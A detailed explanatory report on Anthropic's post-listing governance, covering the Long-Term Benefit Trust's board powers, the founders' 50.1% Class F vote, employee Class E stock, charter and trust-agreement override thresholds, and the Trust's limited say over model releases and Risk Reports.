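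Neither the prospectus cover nor the Reuters story mentions the chief executive's deciding vote in a tie. The earlier charter included that power, but loops expected Anthropic to amend the charter again just before the offering closed, so the earlier text does not prove that the power still exists. It matters only when an even number of directors vote, because a yes-or-no motion cannot tie when seven directors vote.

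The cover also states that the Trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove its directors, which implies at least one exception. The newsletter thezvi, in a close reading of the full filing, notes that the Trust elects a majority of the board but calls one of its seats "trickier". The exact condition could be important because the Trust fills four of the seven seats, the smallest possible majority. If the trustees need someone else's agreement to fill one of them, or can choose only from certain candidates, they cannot be sure of a majority that shares their views.

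The unpublished voting agreement that defines "Founders" predates the listing and may also restrict the trustees' choice of directors, or it may not address that choice at all. The earlier charter specifically permitted the Trust to enter into the agreement, which loops takes as a sign that the Trust is a party to it.

Board terms will also change once most of the co-founders have left and the Class F share no longer exists. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms and about a third of the seats up for election each year. If the Trust wanted to replace several of its directors at once, it would have to remove them rather than wait for an election.

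### Why Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company

The Nasdaq stock exchange, where Anthropic's shares trade, requires most companies to have a majority of independent directors, and it has similar rules for the committees that set executives' pay and nominate directors. Independent directors, broadly, are people who do not work for the company and have no relationship with it that would interfere with their judgment. Nasdaq exempts "controlled companies", in which one person, group or other company holds more than half of the voting power to elect directors.

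Controlled companies usually have a founder, family or parent company that owns a large block of stock. The Reuters story attributes Anthropic's status as a controlled company to the Trust's power over the board. The Trust has no economic interest in the company, but it elects four of the seven directors.

Anthropic uses the exemption for its nominating and corporate governance committee. One member is Daniela Amodei, who is the company's president, the chair of its board and the chief executive's sister. Without the exemption, she ordinarily could not serve on the committee, because executives do not count as independent.

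This result is odd because Anthropic created the Trust as a check independent of management, yet the Trust's power now allows an executive onto a committee that exchange rules normally bar executives from joining. The practical effect on elections may be small, since the trustees choose their own directors whatever the committee recommends, and the founders can already decide who fills the other three seats. But nominating committees often also review directors' performance and recommend members for the board's other committees. If Anthropic's committee does this, Daniela Amodei can take part in those decisions.

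### Expertise in governance and in AI safety

According to its prospectus, Anthropic intends the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The present trustees have experience in most of these areas. Shah has run large health programs, Fontaine works on national security, and Bernanke led a central bank through a financial crisis. Stubbs is a physicist who advises the US government on defense and technology as a member of JASON, an independent group of scientists. None of them made a career in AI safety research. In thezvi's judgment, the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

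Anthropic has given its reasons for individual choices, mostly in statements from Daniela Amodei. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, she said that AI might have larger economic effects than any other modern technology and that he had both studied economic disruption and steered an economy through it. She praised Stubbs for following evidence even when it contradicted the prevailing view in his field, and Shah cited Stubbs's experience running large scientific collaborations. Stubbs said he uses AI tools in his research every day, and he has written about how to keep research reproducible when a model's answers to the same question can vary.

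These reasons make sense if the trustees' main job is to choose directors. That job requires judging character, resisting pressure from executives and recognizing a badly run organization, which a former central banker may do better than a machine learning researcher. Trustees who need technical help can use their right to request resources. A group of trustees drawn from AI safety could also be less independent of Anthropic, since the field is small and many of its members have worked there or hope to.

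In 2023 Anthropic said it expected the trustees to concentrate on extreme events rather than ordinary commercial decisions, for instance by ensuring that the company's leaders had an incentive to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks. Trustees can do this only if they have the technical judgment to recognize a poor evaluation. If Anthropic's staff report that a new model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, and the directors accept the report, the trustees must judge whether the tests were hard enough to decide whether those directors should keep their seats. Without specialists among them, the trustees would have to rely on outside advisers or on Anthropic, whose work they are judging.

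The directors the trustees have elected do not obviously fill the gap. Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan all came from senior positions in business. Narasimhan's background is the most relevant, because drug companies must prove that a product is safe before they may sell it. Daniela Amodei emphasized his record of winning approval for more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry. That experience may help him ask good questions about a model's safety tests, but AI developers have no test for catastrophic risk as settled as the clinical trials that regulators and drug companies have used for decades.

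Of the nine people who have served as trustees, only Christiano was known mainly for technical work on AI safety, and he left before the Trust had elected most of its directors.

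## How founders and investors vote at Anthropic since its stock market listing

Anthropic's Trust elects four of the company's seven directors. Stockholders elect the other three and vote on other matters that Delaware law requires them to approve, such as a merger. Since Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, its seven co-founders have had a majority of those votes through a single share owned by their company, Founder LLC.

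The restated charter sets the voting rights of each class of stock, and Founder LLC presumably has its own agreement about how the founders use their votes. Most of the public detail about both comes from summaries of the prospectus by journalists and lawyers, some based on early drafts. These summaries agree on the main terms but may leave out an exception that would matter in a dispute.

### Class A, Class N and the Class F share

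The public buys Class A stock, which carries one vote a share and a claim on the company's profits. Holders cannot convert it into any other class, according to NDTV Profit. The offering raised a record sum for a small part of the company. Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), which summarizes the final prospectus, lists 980 million shares in the offering and 13.22 billion outstanding afterwards, so the new buyers received about 7.4% of the stock.

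Anthropic's Class N stock has the same economic value as Class A but no vote, except where the law requires one. Amazon holds Class N shares equal to 14.6% of Anthropic's stock. Google and a public benefit fund also hold Class N shares, according to thezvi. Alongside the offering, Google, Nvidia and five other technology companies agreed to buy another 313.25 million Class N shares for $26.0 billion.

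Class N stock keeps Amazon and Google, two major suppliers of computing capacity to Anthropic, out of most stockholder votes. They can still influence the company in other ways, because Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and about $121 billion with Google by 2033. Class N shares generally become Class A shares when transferred to an unaffiliated buyer, so a buyer of Amazon's stake could vote it in ordinary elections even though Amazon cannot.

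The Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters and no economic rights. That percentage stays the same however much Class A stock Anthropic issues, as Popular AI points out. (Two further classes, the Trust's Class T and the employees' Class E, have narrower voting rights.)

Anthropic added the founders' share late. Its leaders previously had no extra voting power, according to *Anthropic prepares to give CEO Dario Amodei extra voting power*, an August Reuters story in The Standard. In Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer compared the seven drafts of the prospectus and found that the first had no founder share and left control with the Trust.

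### The arithmetic of 50.1%

Class A holders together have 49.9% of the general vote, so an investor with 10% of the Class A votes has 4.99% of the general vote. If every Class A holder voted against Founder LLC, they would lose by 50.1% to 49.9%.

That result assumes full turnout, which is rare at a large public company. If holders of 70% of the Class A stock voted, they would cast 34.9% of all possible votes and Founder LLC would cast 50.1%, so the founders would have about 59% of the votes cast.

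The founders also own Class A stock, which votes as part of the 49.9%. The holdings that Financial Express lists for 30 September add up to about 1.70 billion shares, including some options and unvested stock, or at most about 13% of the shares outstanding after the listing. If the founders held 15% of the Class A votes, for example, their share of the total vote would rise by 7.5 points, from 50.1% to 57.6%.

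Founder LLC could not by itself pass a measure that required more than a simple majority. If the measure needed two-thirds of the general vote, Founder LLC would be 16.6 percentage points short, which is about a third of all Class A votes. The founders' own stock could supply some of those votes, but the rest would have to come from outside investors or employees.

Sales of Class N stock can reduce an ordinary investor's share of the vote without affecting the founders' share. Suppose an investor owns 1 billion of 10 billion Class A shares. If Amazon sold its entire stake of about 1.93 billion shares to unaffiliated buyers, the investor's share of the Class A vote would fall from 10% to 8.4%, and its share of the general vote from 4.99% to 4.18%. Founder LLC would still have 50.1% of the general vote.

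### How Founder LLC decides

Founder LLC's members are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Chris Olah, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. Benjamin Mann is not a member, although he has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and the prospectus acknowledges that people often call him a co-founder, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

Each of the seven members has one vote, and a majority of four can direct the Class F share. Each founder holds between 241 million and 245 million shares of Class A stock, according to the September figures. Any four of them can therefore outvote everyone else, although together they have an economic stake of only about 7% in the company.

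Dario Amodei has less personal power under this arrangement than some other founders who run technology companies. Mark Zuckerberg alone has about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to The Standard. Amodei and his sister have two of the seven votes in Founder LLC, so the other five members could overrule them. But those five may be reluctant to, because they have made their careers at a company the siblings lead.

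If the members cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes are generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder has left and the remaining six split three to three over a merger, while Class A holders favor it by 70% to 30%. Founder LLC would then cast 35.07 of its 50.1 points for the merger and 15.03 against. The merger would pass by 70% to 30% overall, the same result as without Founder LLC's votes.

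Three of the six founders can therefore win a vote if most Class A votes are on their side. Protos quotes Anthropic's warning to buyers that they could not change the outcome of a stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote", but a deadlock among the founders seems to be the exception. The lawyer writing for Legal 500 had not expected Anthropic to let the public break a tie.

### When founders leave

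A founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to a Reuters report on a draft of the prospectus, carried by The Straits Times. How easily a founder can be removed could depend on how cause is defined and who applies the definition. If the other members decide, four founders could expel a fifth who disagreed with them. If Anthropic's management decides, the chief executive could influence who votes the share that elects him to the board.

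As members leave, fewer people are needed to control the share:

| Members remaining | Votes needed to direct the Class F share |
|---|---|
| 7 or 6 | 4 |
| 5 or 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 2 or fewer | The arrangement starts to end |

Two people could therefore end up directing 50.1% of the general vote, although any two founders together owned less than 4% of the company in September.

Their stake could also be much smaller by then. The founders have pledged 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity. Someone with 243 million shares would keep about 49 million, or 0.4% of the stock now outstanding. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), citing a report by The Information, described a condition that at least three founders keep a minimum number of shares. Press accounts do not give the minimum or explain how gifts to charity count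 toward it.

The arrangement has no fixed end date. A transition period leading to its end starts only when two or fewer co-founders "or their successors" remain. The word "successors" suggests that someone else can take a departing founder's place, in which case the arrangement could outlast the founders. Even without successors, it could last for decades if three co-founders stay. Thezvi expects it to continue well past the point when Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world.

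### The staggered board that follows

Once the Class F share is gone, Class A holders will have the whole general vote, and an investor with 10% of Class A will have 10% of that vote instead of 4.99%. Anthropic's board will then become staggered, with three-year terms and about a third of the seats up for election each year, according to a Reuters story that KSL carried.

A staggered board of seven might be split into groups of two, two and three, with one group elected each year. Suppose each group includes one of the three seats that stockholders elect, and a rival company has bought 60% of the Class A stock. The rival could fill one of those seats at each of the next three annual meetings. If all directors served one-year terms, it could fill all three at the first meeting. Removing directors early would be difficult, because Delaware's default rule for staggered boards requires cause.

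The timing makes sense as a defense against takeovers. Staggered terms would add little protection until Founder LLC loses its majority of the general vote, because a hostile buyer cannot win any of the three seats before then. Even a buyer who later won all three would be in a minority for as long as the Trust elects the other four directors.

### What the general vote governs

The founders' 50.1% applies only when stockholders vote together on a general matter. The table assumes that Delaware's ordinary rules apply wherever the restated charter doesn't set its own.

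| Decision | Who must agree | Effect of the founders' share |
|---|---|---|
| Electing the three directors the Trust does not elect | Class A and Class F holders, voting together | Fills all three seats |
| Electing the other four directors | The Trust | None |
| Merging or selling the company | The board, then stockholders | Can approve or block the deal at the second stage |
| Amending the charter | The board, then stockholders, and any class whose special rights would suffer | Can block the change or supply an ordinary majority |
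| Passing a stockholder's proposal | Stockholders | Settles the result |
| Choosing the chief executive, setting the budget or releasing a model | The board and the executives it appoints | None directly |
| Selling one's own shares to a bidder | Each holder | None, but the bidder would not gain control |

The draft prospectus from September named Dario and Daniela Amodei to two of the three seats and named no one for the third. Four founders could vote either sibling off the board. They might not need a meeting to do it, unless the restated charter forbids written consent. If removed, Dario Amodei would still be chief executive, because the board decides who holds that job.

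Founder LLC and the Trust together choose every director, but neither can sell the company alone. The Trust's four directors can refuse to approve a merger that the founders want, and the founders can vote down one that those directors approve. If the founders and those directors agree, other stockholders cannot vote the merger down, except in a class vote that the law or the charter requires. The same is true of giving up Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, which by default takes an ordinary charter amendment.

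According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report, Anthropic told investors that its voting structure could make it harder to carry out an unwanted merger, make an offer directly to stockholders or remove directors by a vote. Anthropic also acknowledged that the interests of the Trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other stockholders.

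### What earlier investors gave up

Before the listing, venture capital funds and other early backers held preferred stock, whose holders are usually paid before common stockholders if a company is sold or fails. Holders of voting preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi to the board. The investors also had an unpublished rights agreement with the company and a safeguard against the trustees. Morley and colleagues describe the safeguard as a supermajority vote of stockholders, with a threshold that rises over time.

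Investors no longer have their own board seat, because the Trust and the Class A and Class F holders now fill all seven seats. Razavi or another investor could still serve, but only if Founder LLC voted for them or the Trust chose them. The five classes in the new structure are all common stock, so the preferred holders have apparently also lost their separate class vote.

It is less clear what happened to the investors' rights agreement. Such agreements commonly give investors the right to receive regular financial information and to buy part of any new share issue, and those rights usually end when a company lists. Investors often keep a right to make the company register their shares for public sale. Anthropic's agreement may follow this pattern, but press accounts of the prospectus do not show whether it does.

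Anthropic asked its stockholders in September to approve the founders' new voting power, according to Business Standard. They had reason to agree, since a listing would let them sell shares that had been hard to trade. Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days after the prospectus before they can sell all their stock, and the founders and some larger holders must wait up to 365 days, though Anthropic is releasing portions earlier. Investors can also now read audited annual accounts and quarterly results without relying on a private contract.

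### The arguments over founder control

Anthropic told investors that its seven co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". According to The Straits Times, the prospectus presents Founder LLC as a way to serve the common good while protecting the company's leaders from market pressure. Anthropic also said it had passed up commercial opportunities, such as image and video generators, so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. Stockholders with a majority of the vote might have preferred the revenue. The founders' pledge to give 80% of their equity to charity also supports the company's case, because they will keep less of any gain from a higher share price.

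Those choices show how the founders tend to decide, but Anthropic made them before the founders had any extra votes, so they don't show that the founders needed a majority. A listed company faces more pressure than a private one, so the past may be a poor guide. But the Trust already elects most of the board, and Anthropic's first draft of the prospectus relied on the Trust alone. The founders' share adds protection mainly where stockholders vote directly, on mergers, charter amendments and the three remaining directors. That protection also depends on executives, whereas the Trust was supposed to be independent of them.

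The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), an association of pension funds and other large investors, opposes arrangements of this kind at any company. Its policy, strengthened in 2025, is that every share of common stock should have one vote and that companies should not separate voting rights from economic ownership by other means. CII's *Responding to Stealth Dual-Class Stock* explains that insiders with outsized votes are less accountable to the people whose money is at risk. At Anthropic, people with at most about 13% of the stock have at least 50.1% of the general vote, and the arrangement has no fixed end date.

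Supporters of founder control can reply that buyers knew the terms. Anthropic created the share before it sold any stock to the public and disclosed it on the prospectus cover. The lawyer writing for Legal 500 considers this the right approach and contrasts it with Cloudflare, an internet company whose founders are in court after trying to increase their control seven years after listing. The terms do not seem to have deterred investors. Anthropic sold its shares above the expected price range, and the first trade was 34% above the sale price.

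That reply is weaker for investors who do not choose their stocks. In October, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, who oversees the city's pension funds, urged Anthropic to delay its listing until it had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development, according to CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*. Only about $7 million of the funds' more than $325 billion was exposed to Anthropic at the time. But the funds track the Russell 3000, an index of American stocks, and would "automatically become long-term investors" once it included Anthropic, his office said, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*.

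Levine wanted Anthropic to be more cautious, which complicates the argument that founders need protection from investors who care only about profit. Founder LLC can outvote stockholders who want a slower company as easily as those who want a faster one. An ordinary stockholder who loses such a vote can sell, but a fund that tracks an index generally has to keep the shares.

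## Who can change, override or end Anthropic's Trust

The founders' 50.1% vote does not apply to the four board seats that Anthropic's Trust fills. Taking those seats from the trustees requires changing the Trust's rules. Anthropic has said since 2023 that if enough stockholders agree, they can do this without the trustees' consent. The rules are in the charter, which anyone can order from Delaware, and the trust agreement, which was still private in October 2026.

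### The failsafe that Anthropic described in 2023

When it announced the Trust, Anthropic wrote that "failsafe" provisions allowed "sufficiently large supermajorities" of stockholders to change the Trust and its powers, but it gave no percentages. The company expected that the trustees would agree most changes with the board or the other stockholders, and it kept the failsafe because the design was an experiment.

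Morley and colleagues, who drafted the arrangement, listed three ways to make an amendment that could materially alter the Trust or its rights:

- The trustees and the stockholders agree to it.
- The trustees and the directors agree to it, but only before the trustees gain the power to elect most of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders approves it, whatever the trustees think.

The time limit on agreements with the directors makes sense because, once the trustees choose most of the directors, an agreement between the two groups does little to check either.

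*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, responded that outsiders could not tell how hard an override would be without knowing the percentages. It argued that a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough stock to force one. The post also raised concerns about the right of the company and long-term stockholders to enforce the trust agreement.

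The worry about enforcement is probably overstated, because someone who can enforce a trust can ordinarily sue the trustees for breaking its terms but cannot overrule them if they comply. Still, the terms are private, so outsiders cannot tell how easily a trustee might break one.

### The thresholds in the 2024 charter

The percentages became public in mid-2024, when the newsletter obtained the charter from Delaware. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* explains that Article IV(D), which governs the Class T stock, defines a "Transfer Approval Threshold". Stockholders can reach it through separate votes by three groups or through one combined vote. The Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board on the "Final Phase-In Date" in November 2024, and the percentages rose a year later.

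| Stock that votes | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' voting common stock | Majority | At least 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | Majority | At least 50% |
| All other voting preferred stock, counted together | Majority | At least 75% |
| Alternative to the three votes above: all stock with a general vote, counted together | At least 75% | At least 85% |

The Trust's own stock does not count toward the combined vote, and non-voting preferred stock does not count toward any of these figures. An investor with a large economic stake but no vote therefore could not help reach the threshold. Amazon and Google have held non-voting Class N stock since the listing, so the original concern about them is less pressing.

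The threshold applies to any amendment of Article IV(D) or of the charter's article on amendments, which AI Lab Watch numbers as IX in one passage and XI in another. At least 75% of the board must also approve. On the five-member board of 2024, that meant four directors, so any two could block an amendment, but the Trust had appointed only one director.

Anthropic had said that the required supermajorities would increase as the Trust's power phased in, but in the charter they rise only once, a year after the phase-in ended. During that year the Trust was entitled to elect most of the board, while bare majorities of the three groups were enough on the stockholders' side. (The Series A requirement fell slightly in November 2025, from a majority to exactly half.) AI Lab Watch wrote that Anthropic's description would be "odd and misleading" if it referred to the charter, and suggested that it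 might refer to the trust agreement instead.

A buyer could also try to reach the threshold by acquiring stock. The charter required Anthropic to give the Trust five calendar days' notice, so that it could intervene, before a sale or transfer of stock with at least 50% of the voting power. Five days might be enough, since the trustees can replace their directors without anyone else's vote. But a buyer who stopped at 49% would not trigger the notice. AI Lab Watch would have preferred a trigger of 2%.

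Article IV(D) of the charter seemed to contradict the amendment rules. AI Lab Watch read it to mean that the Class T stock lasts until the Trust itself decides to convert it, and that Anthropic cannot take away the holder's powers before then. The newsletter called its own reading "crazy", because the amendment threshold would then have little effect, and set the problem aside.

### Where a stockholder override could be

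In October 2026, loops read the charter that Anthropic had amended the month before and found a similar restriction. Under Article IV(D)(4)(b), Class T stock can become ordinary common stock only if the Trust consents and supermajorities of several other classes approve. Nothing in the charter seemed to let the other stockholders override the Trust. Anthropic had said that they could, so loops inferred that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement.

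The lawyers' account seems to conflict with this. Morley and colleagues wrote that the trust agreement, the charter and the main agreements between the company and the Trust use "a single, harmonized set of processes" for amendments, which would mean that the charter should contain the override too. The 2024 charter had an article on amending the Trust's rights, and AI Lab Watch's summary of it doesn't mention any need for the trustees' consent. Anthropic may have changed that article by 2026, or loops may not have counted it as an override because it also requires the board's approval.

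Delaware law gives a better reason to accept the inference. The Trust owns all of the Class T stock, so section 242 gives it a separate vote on any amendment that would harm that stock's special rights, even if the charter doesn't provide one. The Trust can therefore block an amendment that would reduce the number of directors it elects, even if every other stockholder supports it. This may also explain the clause that puzzled AI Lab Watch.

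Anyone seeking to override unwilling trustees would therefore have to control how they cast the Class T vote, or replace them with people who will cast it differently. Either power would probably be in the trust agreement. The "harmonized" processes may mean that the agreement requires the same stockholder percentages as the charter, but no board vote.

There are ways around a class vote. A charter can make a class's powers end automatically, without an amendment, when certain other stockholders vote to end them. loops found no such term in Anthropic's charter, although Anthropic restated the charter again for the listing. Delaware also generally lets a merger extinguish a class's rights without a separate vote, unless the charter protects the class against mergers. But the board has to approve a merger, and the Trust has the right to elect most of the board. AI Lab Watch thought the charter's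 protections for the Trust looked genuine, but its author did not claim the legal expertise to spot a hidden loophole.

### An attempted override, vote by vote

Suppose in August 2026, before the listing, the trustees plan to fill their empty board seat with someone who wants to delay Anthropic's next model. Several founders and investors object and propose a charter amendment that would let the Trust elect one director instead of four. Assume the 2024 amendment rules still apply, with the higher percentages.

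The proposal goes first to the board, where it needs 75% of the votes, or five of the six sitting directors. Even if Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi all voted for it, they would need two of the Trust's three directors: Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Any two of those three could stop the amendment. If the rule also counts the empty seventh seat, the proposal needs six votes and a single director could stop it. The trustees could also remove a director who seemed likely to support the amendment.

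Even if the board approved, the stockholders would have to vote next, with at least 75% of the founders' voting stock in favor. If "Founders" means the seven members of Founder LLC, and the September holdings reported in Financial Express are a fair guide, any five of them own less than 72% of the group's stock. At least six would therefore have to agree, and any two could block approval together. Owners of more than half of the Series A stock, or of more than a quarter of the other voting preferred stock, could also block it. Supporters could try the combined vote instead, but holders of just over 15% could block that.

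Even with all these votes, the amendment would need the approval of the Class T stock. It would fail, because the trustees would vote all of that stock against it.

The supporters then turn to the trust agreement. Suppose stockholders can amend it by the same percentages, as the lawyers' description suggests. The supporters already have those votes, so they amend the agreement to let stockholders replace the trustees, and they choose five people who oppose the delay. The new trustees remove Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan and elect four directors of their own, so the supporters no longer need the charter amendment.

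In this version, six founders and the required preferred stockholders take control of the Trust's seats without the consent of any trustee or any director the Trust elected. The attempt fails if the trust agreement sets a higher percentage or lets stockholders change only minor terms. The result therefore depends on the trust agreement, even though most of the visible protections are in the charter.

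### The employees' Class E stock

Anthropic could not have kept the 2024 thresholds unchanged after its listing, because they depend on votes by preferred stock and the new structure has only common stock. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a Lebanese news site's summary of the final prospectus, reports that the Class T share still has its own conditions for amendment. Those conditions may involve the employees' new stock.

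Anthropic describes Class E on the cover of its prospectus as stock for employees other than the co-founders, with no economic rights and a vote "only on certain limited matters", which Popular AI calls "specified protections". The Information had earlier reported, according to Business Standard, that Anthropic planned to use the employees' votes as tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

After a close reading of the full filing, thezvi concluded that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the Trust. They probably do have that power, since the claim rests on that close reading and fits the description of Class E as a vote on protections. How difficult an override would be is less clear, because neither the prospectus cover nor Libnanews gives the percentage of Class E votes required. A bare majority of employees would be much easier to win than three-quarters. The restated charter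 should give the required percentage.

The report about tie-breakers suggests that employees may decide when Founder LLC and the Trust disagree. If so, they could also side with the Trust, so the trustees would have a reason to explain their decisions to Anthropic's staff as well as its directors.

The trustees may have agreed to this arrangement. If the charter for the listing reduced the rights of the Class T stock, section 242 would normally have required the Trust's approval.

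According to thezvi, Anthropic allots Class E votes to employees almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. An employee who has pledged no shares would therefore have few or no votes.

Tying votes to pledged stock gives the most votes to people who have promised to give away the most, so they will keep less of any profit from rushing a model to market. But only people with a lot of stock can pledge a lot of it, and early employees usually have the most. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September. If 100 early employees pledged a million shares each and 5,000 others pledged 5,000 each, the early employees would have 80% of the votes.

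Employees also work for the founders, so an employee who votes against an override the founders want is opposing the people who decide on promotions and budgets. Some would do it anyway, especially if they joined Anthropic because of its stated concern with safety, but it would be hard for those who depend on their salaries.

Founder LLC ordinarily directs its Class F share by a majority of its members, but Libnanews reports that some of its decisions require a higher threshold. If overriding the Trust is one of those decisions, a minority of the founders could block it.

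Class E stock expires when the Class F share does, so any override that depends on those two classes should lapse with them. According to Libnanews, if the number of eligible founders stays below three for 90 consecutive days, Anthropic takes back the Class F share after another 450 days, about a year and a half in total. Thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, though the charter or the trust agreement could still give other stockholders an override then.

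### If the Class T share is converted or changes hands

Conversion would end almost all of the Trust's power over the board because, under the charter that loops read, the Class T stock would become ordinary common stock. If the single share converted one for one, the Trust would own one ordinary share out of about 13 billion, worth $83 at the offering price.

The four directors' seats would still exist, and the stockholders with a general vote would fill them unless the charter assigns them to someone else. While the Class F share lasts, Founder LLC has a majority of that vote, so four founders could choose the entire board. After the share expires, Class A holders would elect the directors. The founders therefore have more to gain from a conversion now than outside investors do.

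Transferring the share, by contrast, would give the new holder the power to elect four directors. The trustees cannot simply sell the share, but the phrase "Transfer Approval Threshold" suggests that the charter allowed a transfer if enough stockholders approved. The share might also need a new holder if stockholders dissolved the Trust, which loops presumes some large majority of them can do under the trust agreement.

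Anthropic's prospectus covers the possibility that someone not committed to the company's mission will obtain the Class T stock. According to a Reuters story on KSL, directors would still have to follow the "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". The filing's stated aim is to preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change.

That would be a weak substitute for the Trust. If a large cloud company obtained the share, it would have no duty as a trustee to consider humanity's long-term benefit when it chose directors. It could elect four people who sincerely thought faster releases were good for everyone, and replace any who changed their minds. The directors' duty to balance safety against profit would do little to prevent this.

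### Failed trustees and cautious ones

Some kind of override is easy to defend, because the trustees choose their own successors and the Trust has no beneficiaries who can complain. Anthropic argued in 2023 that arrangements like this are rarely right on the first try. Without a failsafe, a badly designed trust could keep electing most of the board of one of the world's most valuable companies.

The right to enforce the trust agreement in court covers only some of the ways trustees can fail. If four trustees split evenly over every candidate and left two board seats empty for a year, they might not have broken any term of the agreement, so a judge might have nothing to enforce. An override would let stockholders replace them. Even AI Lab Watch, which objected to the secrecy, accepted that another group might need power over the Trust in case it collapsed or did something illegitimate.

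If enough stockholders agree, they can apparently use the failsafe that Anthropic and its lawyers described merely because they dislike a decision the trustees made lawfully and carefully. A narrower version might let stockholders replace trustees only after an independent person found serious neglect, without letting them change the Trust's powers.

AI Lab Watch also argued that an override can restrain trustees even if nobody uses it. For example, a trustee might have to choose between a board candidate who would probably vote to delay a dangerous model and one who would ask good questions and then approve it. If she expects the first choice to provoke an override, she may choose the second and keep the Trust's powers for a more serious occasion. Outsiders would see only an ordinary appointment, so the lack of any public override is poor evidence that the trustees feel free to act.

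How much the power to override the trustees matters depends on the threshold for using it. Trustees with two allies among the founders have little to fear if two founders can block an override. But if four founders and a bare majority of employees' votes are enough, the trustees have to consider their popularity inside the company before every difficult appointment.

Abolishing the override would not remove all of the pressure on Anthropic's trustees. OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. He was back within five days, after a campaign by Microsoft and by employees who held valuable equity, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could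 not happen at Anthropic. But a threat by most of Anthropic's staff to resign would put pressure on the trustees whether or not the staff had Class E votes.

The stronger objection today is about who holds the override. In 2023, the lawyers presented it as protection for stockholders against the trustees. If thezvi is right, it is now held by the founders and employees, several of whom the Trust is supposed to check. If the trustees elected directors to replace Dario Amodei, a group in which he and employees who report to him have votes could override them. Employees who have pledged their stock may well be better judges of AI risk than outside investors, but they are not independent of management.

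Companies keep many harmless contracts private, so the secrecy of the trust agreement does not imply that its details would look bad. AI Lab Watch suspected that this was why Anthropic kept it private, but the newsletter found no major problem in the charter once it had a copy. It made the modest request that Anthropic publish the percentages, or let an auditor read the agreement and report on it, and promise to announce any changes. Before the listing, stockholders could have rewritten the agreement without the public finding out, because the Trust does not have to make public filings. Listed companies generally have to report a change of control within four business days, so an override that gave the Trust's four seats to someone else would now probably become public.

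## Who can stop a model release at Anthropic

The trustees could not order Anthropic to hold back a model, even if they had no reason to fear an override. In 2023 a company spokesperson said the Trust "could not remove the CEO or President (or any other employee of Anthropic)" and that this would not change once the Trust elected most of the board, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)*. The 2026 prospectus describes no such power either.

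Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions. It appeared on 22 October, four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus and the previously private trust agreement. The description is true in a narrow sense, because the trustees must approve one kind of risk report and can try to block other decisions by changing the board, but neither power is a general right to halt a release.

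### Notice, information and advice

According to Morley and colleagues, the charter entitles the trustees to advance notice of "certain key actions by the board" that may materially affect the company's business or organization. A new model could affect the business, but the clause may not apply if management decides on the release. The rule on transfers of a sufficiently capable model, which loops found, probably concerns handing over the model itself, whereas most customers only send requests to a copy of Claude that Anthropic or a cloud company runs.

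The trustees' separate agreement with Anthropic gives them a right to request information, which should cover a model's test results. But the trustees have to know what to ask for, and Morley and colleagues mention no deadline for the company to answer. If Anthropic took two weeks to assemble the results, it might comply with the agreement and still release the model before the trustees received them.

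Regular briefings should help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing the risks of its models, has required them since Anthropic revised it on 29 April.

The evidence for the trustees' advisory role comes mostly from company announcements. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*, which relays one of them, does not mention any duty for Anthropic to ask for the trustees' advice before a release, or to wait for it. Neither does Anthropic's announcement introducing Cuéllar as a trustee.

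### Risk reports that need the Trust's approval

Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic writes Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and explain why it is continuing to develop and deploy them. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) says that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the assessments are adequate and on the plans that follow. But the board and the Trust must both approve a report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the danger from other companies' AI.

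Suppose a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. If management's main argument for releasing it is that a competitor's model already gives the same help, the trustees can withhold approval. If management argues instead that its filters will catch nearly every dangerous request, it apparently doesn't need their approval. Management writes the argument, so it has some control over whether the trustees must approve the release.

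GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which analyzes an earlier version of the policy, describes approval as necessary when a decision is "partly based" on marginal risk. Sharma instead uses the word "heavily", which would let management use the competitor's model as a supporting argument without seeking approval.

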